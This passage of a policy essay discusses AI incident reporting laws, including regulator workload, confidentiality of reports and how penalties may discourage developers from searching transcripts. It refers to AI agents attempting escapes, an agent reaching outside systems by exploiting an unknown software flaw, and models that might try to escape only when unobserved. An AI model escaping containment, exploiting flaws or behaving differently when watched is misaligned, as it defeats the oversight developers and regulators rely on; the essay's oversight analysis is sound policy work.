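Every rule that catches more incidents also catches more events that turn out not to matter. Canada's regulator received 449 exposure reports from 2016 to 2022 and ruled out 88 of them, about one in five, after investigation.

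AI regulators would face far larger numbers. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the European unit that polices the most advanced models had 36 people in August. If developers sent it 20,000 incidents a year, the low end of the "tens of thousands" that Axios reported, each person would handle about 556, or more than two every working day. Sidhu and colleagues warn that company staff must also review and validate large volumes of automated alerts, and that this burden could grow as the systems grow.

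Sorting incidents by severity would reduce the work of reporting. Developers could report within days any case that reached an outside system. Every quarter, they could send totals for failed attempts and contained escapes, along with the number of runs and environments they searched. The regulator would lose detail on minor cases but gain the denominators it now lacks for calculating incident rates.

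Reports can also reveal weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw in software that many other companies run, and a leaked description would have helped attackers. The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from freedom of information requests. The FRONTIER Act would allow only officials who need the information to see it, and would require annual anonymised totals for Congress and the president, starting by 1 January 2028.

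The Sunshine Project exposed the infection at Texas A&M through a public records request, and these exemptions would block similar requests for AI reports. The regulator could receive more reports without the public learning any more than before. Delaying publication would protect unpatched software while withholding less from the public. For example, the regulator could publish each case after 90 days unless the developer shows that the flaw is still open.

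### Defensive under-searching

A more serious danger is that a strict rule discourages developers from looking for incidents. Nearly every deadline in these laws and bills starts when the developer learns of an incident, and a developer that never searches its transcripts will learn of very few.

Less searching by developers could outweigh the gain from better reporting. Suppose 100 incidents happen, and staff notice half of them, recognise all of those as incidents and report 60 per cent, so the regulator hears about 30. A new penalty raises the reporting share to 90 per cent but makes developers search less, and the detection share falls to 30 per cent. The regulator then hears about 27, slightly fewer than before, even though developers report almost every incident they find.

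Training poses a related risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer under pressure to reduce escapes could end up with models that don't try to escape, or with models that try only when nobody is watching. Either outcome would reduce the number of reports.

Reporting rules would shrink the gap if they required developers to search for incidents as well as report them. A rule could set a minimum share of high-risk runs for developers to review, require them to keep transcripts for a fixed period, and have inspectors plant test cases to check whether the review catches them. The FRONTIER Act would begin to do this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify safety incidents and having an independent auditor check every year whether they had followed their published description. But each developer would write its own description, subject to minimum requirements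 that the government has yet to set, and a vague description would be easy to comply with.

Penalties should also encourage developers to look for old incidents and report them. A developer that finds an old incident through its own search and reports it promptly should face little or no penalty for the delay, while one that had the transcripts and never looked should not be able to use ignorance as a defense. Without that difference, Anthropic would have faced the smallest penalty for the January incident if nobody had ever found it.
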